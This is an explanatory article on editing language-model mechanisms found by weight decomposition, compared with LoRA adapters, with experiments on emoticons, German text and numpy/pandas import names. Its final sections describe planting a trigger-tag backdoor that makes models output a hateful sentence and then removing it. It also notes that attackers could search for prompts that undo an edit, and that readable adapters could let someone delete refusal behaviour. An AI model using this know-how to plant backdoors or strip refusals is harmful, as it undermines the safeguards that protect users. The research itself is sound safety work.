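A colon can start an emoticon, but it can also introduce a list or separate hours from minutes. An edit that made the model write "o" after every colon would ruin a lot of ordinary text, so it has to act on the model's internal representation of an emoticon. Bushnaq and colleagues found six parts in one MLP matrix of the third layer that were active on the first characters of emoticons and had little or no activity elsewhere. They chose one of the six and replaced its write direction U:

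W' = W − (U + αu/‖u‖)Vᵀ

The vector u is the direction that makes the model predict "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. The edit replaces the old part UVᵀ with −α(u/‖u‖)Vᵀ. The minus sign is needed because this part's reading is negative on emoticons. If the reading is −2 and α is 3, the new part adds −3 × −2 = 6 units in the direction of "o". If the reading is zero, it adds nothing. Like ROME's update, the change has rank one, but its read direction comes from the decomposition, while ROME's comes from the activations for a chosen subject.

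The researchers measured side effects in two ways, each an average of the KL divergence between the original model's predictions p₀ and the edited model's predictions p:

D_surrounding = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p) over the 20 tokens before and the 20 after an emoticon's first character

D_global = average of KL(p₀ ‖ p) over all tokens in the dataset on which the part is not needed

For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters on the same matrix, using either 10 or 947 examples. Each example was a token on which the emoticon part was needed, with 20 tokens on either side. The loss rewarded predicting "o" after that token and penalised changes to predictions elsewhere in the passage.

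With 10 training examples, LoRA had a better trade-off than the hand edit between predicting "o" and changing predictions on the surrounding tokens, but a worse trade-off when changes were measured across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA was better than the hand edit on both measures. The difference is probably due to the amount of ordinary text in the training examples. The 10 examples contain only about 400 other tokens, all close to emoticons, so training did little to prevent changes to predictions on other kinds of writing. The 947 examples contain almost 38,000 other tokens.

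The comparison favoured LoRA in one respect, because LoRA's training directly penalised the kind of side effect that the researchers then measured. The hand edit was the first one they tried, and they made it without accounting for the layer after the edited matrix. That layer may have turned part of the change into unwanted effects.

In other respects the comparison favoured the hand edit. Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose emoticons after seeing that the model had a few parts devoted to them. The decomposition also supplied the adapters' training examples, so a developer without a decomposition would have had to find and label examples in some other way. That would not be hard for emoticons, but it could be hard for a behaviour such as subtle flattery. The researchers think their method is most promising where labelled data is hard to get or where people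 need to understand the edit.

### Prompts and retraining

Both side-effect measures are averages, and so is the measure of success, the probability of "o" on tokens where the edited part is active. If the model recognises some emoticons without using that part, the hand edit does not change its predictions on them, and the test does not count them as failures. The other five emoticon parts, which the edit did not touch, suggest that such cases may exist.

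Nobody searched for prompts that would make the edited model produce an ordinary smile emoticon again. An attacker might look for a passage in which the edited part stays inactive, or one in which the rest of the model predicts a closing bracket too strongly for the edit to override. LoRA could have the same weaknesses. It might also cover some emoticons that the edited part misses, since gradient descent can choose a new read direction, but its training examples came only from passages where that part was needed.

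No one retrained the edited models either. Ordinary chat logs contain many smiling emoticons, so even harmless fine-tuning might undo either change. The emoticon experiment is the most careful comparison so far between LoRA and an edit to an identified mechanism, but it does not test the commenter's prediction about the worst case.

### Switching off German with one number

In June 2026, Bushnaq tried a different edit in a post on LessWrong, using the same model and the same decomposition. The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German text without harming its English. The edit leaves both directions of a part as they are and trains only the number m in front of it, which changes the matrix by

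ΔW = (m − 1)UVᵀ

Setting m = 1 leaves the model unchanged, m = 0 removes the part, and a negative m makes the part write in the opposite direction.

Bushnaq first trained the numbers for 16 parts that seemed related to German. With little German text, this damaged English less than LoRA at rank 1 did, but as the amount of text grew, LoRA matched it and then did better. According to automatically written labels, most of the parts concerned foreign languages in general. Only one label mentioned German alone, so Bushnaq dropped the other 15 parts and trained just the number for that one.

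The next table shows how much German text each method needed to reduce the model to chance on German while raising its loss on English by less than 0.1. Chance is a loss of about 10.8, the loss from assigning every token the same probability.

| Method | Numbers trained | German tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| One part rescaled | 1 | about 4 |
| LoRA, rank 1 | about 55,000 | 32 |
| LoRA, rank 4 | about 221,000 | 32 |

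Bushnaq admits that this is in a sense cheating. Both the decomposition and the labelling of its parts had already used German text. A developer starting from nothing would need far more resources for the one-number edit than for an adapter, unless many edits could share a single decomposition.

A mistake revealed side effects that are more interesting than the savings. The penalty on side effects should have covered everything except German, but it covered only English. With 2,048 German tokens, LoRA and the 16-part edit often badly damaged French, Spanish and Italian as well. The one-part edit left French and Spanish almost untouched, although nothing in its training protected them. It did damage Italian, and the texts that activated the part suggested that its label, "German", was incomplete.

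A LoRA adapter on only the matrix that contains the German part needed less German text than adapters on every matrix, but it still harmed the other languages. The restricted edit's advantage therefore came from choosing the right directions within that matrix. The edit behaved better on inputs left out of its training, which is evidence for one part of the case for interpretability-based editing. However, those inputs were ordinary French and Spanish, not prompts designed to recover the German.

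Anyone with the same decomposition could easily reverse the edit by setting m back to 1. Bushnaq did not test how quickly retraining would restore German in a model edited by either method. It is also unclear whether an SAE could have done as well. When a reader asked, Bushnaq replied that the closest SAE equivalent was hard to define because SAE directions describe activations, not weights. A constant steering vector against German would also affect text with no German in it.

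### Restricting LoRA to identified parts

Changing a single number can strengthen, weaken or invert something the model already does, but it cannot teach the model anything new. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a compromise, which is to train a low-rank update but restrict its read or write directions to those of chosen parts. For the emoticon edit, developers could keep the part's read direction V and train only the write direction by gradient descent. The edited matrix has 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, so an ordinary rank-one adapter would train 3,840 numbers and the restricted one only 768. Training could also account for the later layer that the hand edit ignored.

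The post on German describes a more ambitious version. A developer would specify which parts the new behaviour should connect, and training would work out the connections. This would give the developer some control over what the model learns, including in situations the training data does not cover.

Fixing the read direction limits worst-case performance. If V · x is zero for some input, UVᵀx is also zero, whatever U is. Training the write direction cannot then make the constraint hold on that input, even if the developer finds the failure and adds it to the training data. Ordinary LoRA could learn to read a new direction. A restricted adapter can act only on inputs that activate the parts the developer has listed, so the developer would want to add to the list as testing turned up failures. Nobody has yet published results for an adapter restricted in this way.

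### Decomposing only the relevant mechanisms

Splitting up a whole model takes a lot of computing, and this one, with 67 million parameters, is tiny by current standards. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) describes a version that needs less computing because it looks only for the parts a model uses on chosen inputs. One catch-all part in each matrix holds everything else. Training also includes ordinary text, with the catch-all part switched on, so that the specific parts found interfere with other inputs as little as possible. With about 7% of the computing used for the full decomposition, the method found the parts of the same four-layer model that process CSS, a language for styling web pages.

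They then edited a 12-layer model with 85 million parameters, excluding those that represent its vocabulary. Python programmers usually import the common libraries numpy and pandas as "np" and "pd", and the model had memorised both names. Removing the parts specific to these names stopped the model from completing either one, while the KL divergence on other text stayed below 0.01. The researchers also swapped the write directions of two pairs of parts, which made the model import numpy as "pd" and pandas as "np". After this swap, the divergence was below 0.1 on most tokens of ordinary text.

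The swap is the better evidence that the parts are real mechanisms, because the decomposition was not trained to make swaps work. Training without ordinary text produced parts that reproduced the two completions equally well, but removing them caused heavy side effects.

Vigouroux and Sharkey measured the side effects of removing each part by the 99th percentile of the divergence over more than 100,000 tokens, which they call the worst case. This is stricter than an average, but about 1,000 of those tokens could have changed more. The measure also covers only ordinary text and only damage to other behaviour. They report no LoRA baseline, no search for prompts that recover the erased names and no retraining.

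Backup mechanisms are a more basic problem. A decomposition searches for the smallest set of parts that reproduces the output, so if two mechanisms do the same job, it may omit one. Vigouroux and Sharkey built a small model with two attention layers, each able to copy a number on its own, and their method missed many of the parts involved. They found no sign of this for "np" and "pd", but preliminary evidence of it for CSS. An edit based on an incomplete list might appear to work perfectly until an unusual prompt or some retraining activated the missing mechanism. Searching for the smallest set of parts may therefore make the commenter's prediction less likely to hold.

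### Adapters that people can read

Developers can avoid decomposing the original model if they only want to understand what fine-tuning has added. An ordinary adapter of rank two or more is hard to read because its individual directions are arbitrary. With read directions a₁ and a₂ and write directions b₁ and b₂, for example,

b₁a₁ᵀ + b₂a₂ᵀ = b₁(a₁ + a₂)ᵀ + (b₂ − b₁)a₂ᵀ

Both sides are the same update, so nothing in the adapter's behaviour reveals which pairs of directions are the meaningful ones.

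Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery*, remove most of this ambiguity by letting only a few pairs act at a time. Their adapter computes all its readings, sets the negative ones to zero, and keeps only the k largest:

ΔWx = (α/r) B TopK(max(0, Ax))

The Gemma-2-2B experiment used 64 pairs per matrix and kept 8 for each token. Each pair works like a steering vector that switches on under a learned condition. Training uses only the ordinary fine-tuning loss, without the SAE's additional loss for reconstructing activations.

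To test it, they planted a backdoor in three models of about 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. The training data contained 10,000 ordinary instructions and 500 copies with a trigger tag. The models learned to answer the tagged copies by repeating a hateful sentence. The researchers then ranked the pairs by their contribution to this reply and looked for the smallest group that passed two tests on a separate set of prompts. Removing the group had to eliminate the backdoor completely, and keeping only that group had to leave the backdoor about as reliable as before.

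On new prompts with the trigger, removing the group stopped the hateful reply in at least 99.9% of cases. When the adapters covered several layers, the models still followed instructions nearly as well as models never trained on the poisoned data. The groups were up to ten times smaller than those in ordinary LoRA adapters of the same rank, where the backdoor took up at least half the adapter.

Unusually, these results come from models large enough to be useful, and the test used the input meant to cause the failure. But the researchers knew the trigger and used it to find the group. A developer who suspects a backdoor usually doesn't know its trigger, and a model that shows no backdoor behaviour on 99.9% of triggered prompts could still show it on a prompt that an attacker searches for.

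The method also covers only what the adapter has added, so it cannot find or remove dangerous knowledge already in the base model. If a developer used such an adapter to teach refusals, its readable structure would help an auditor check what the model had learned. The same structure could also help someone with the weights find and delete the few pairs responsible for refusing, while keeping any useful skills the adapter had taught.
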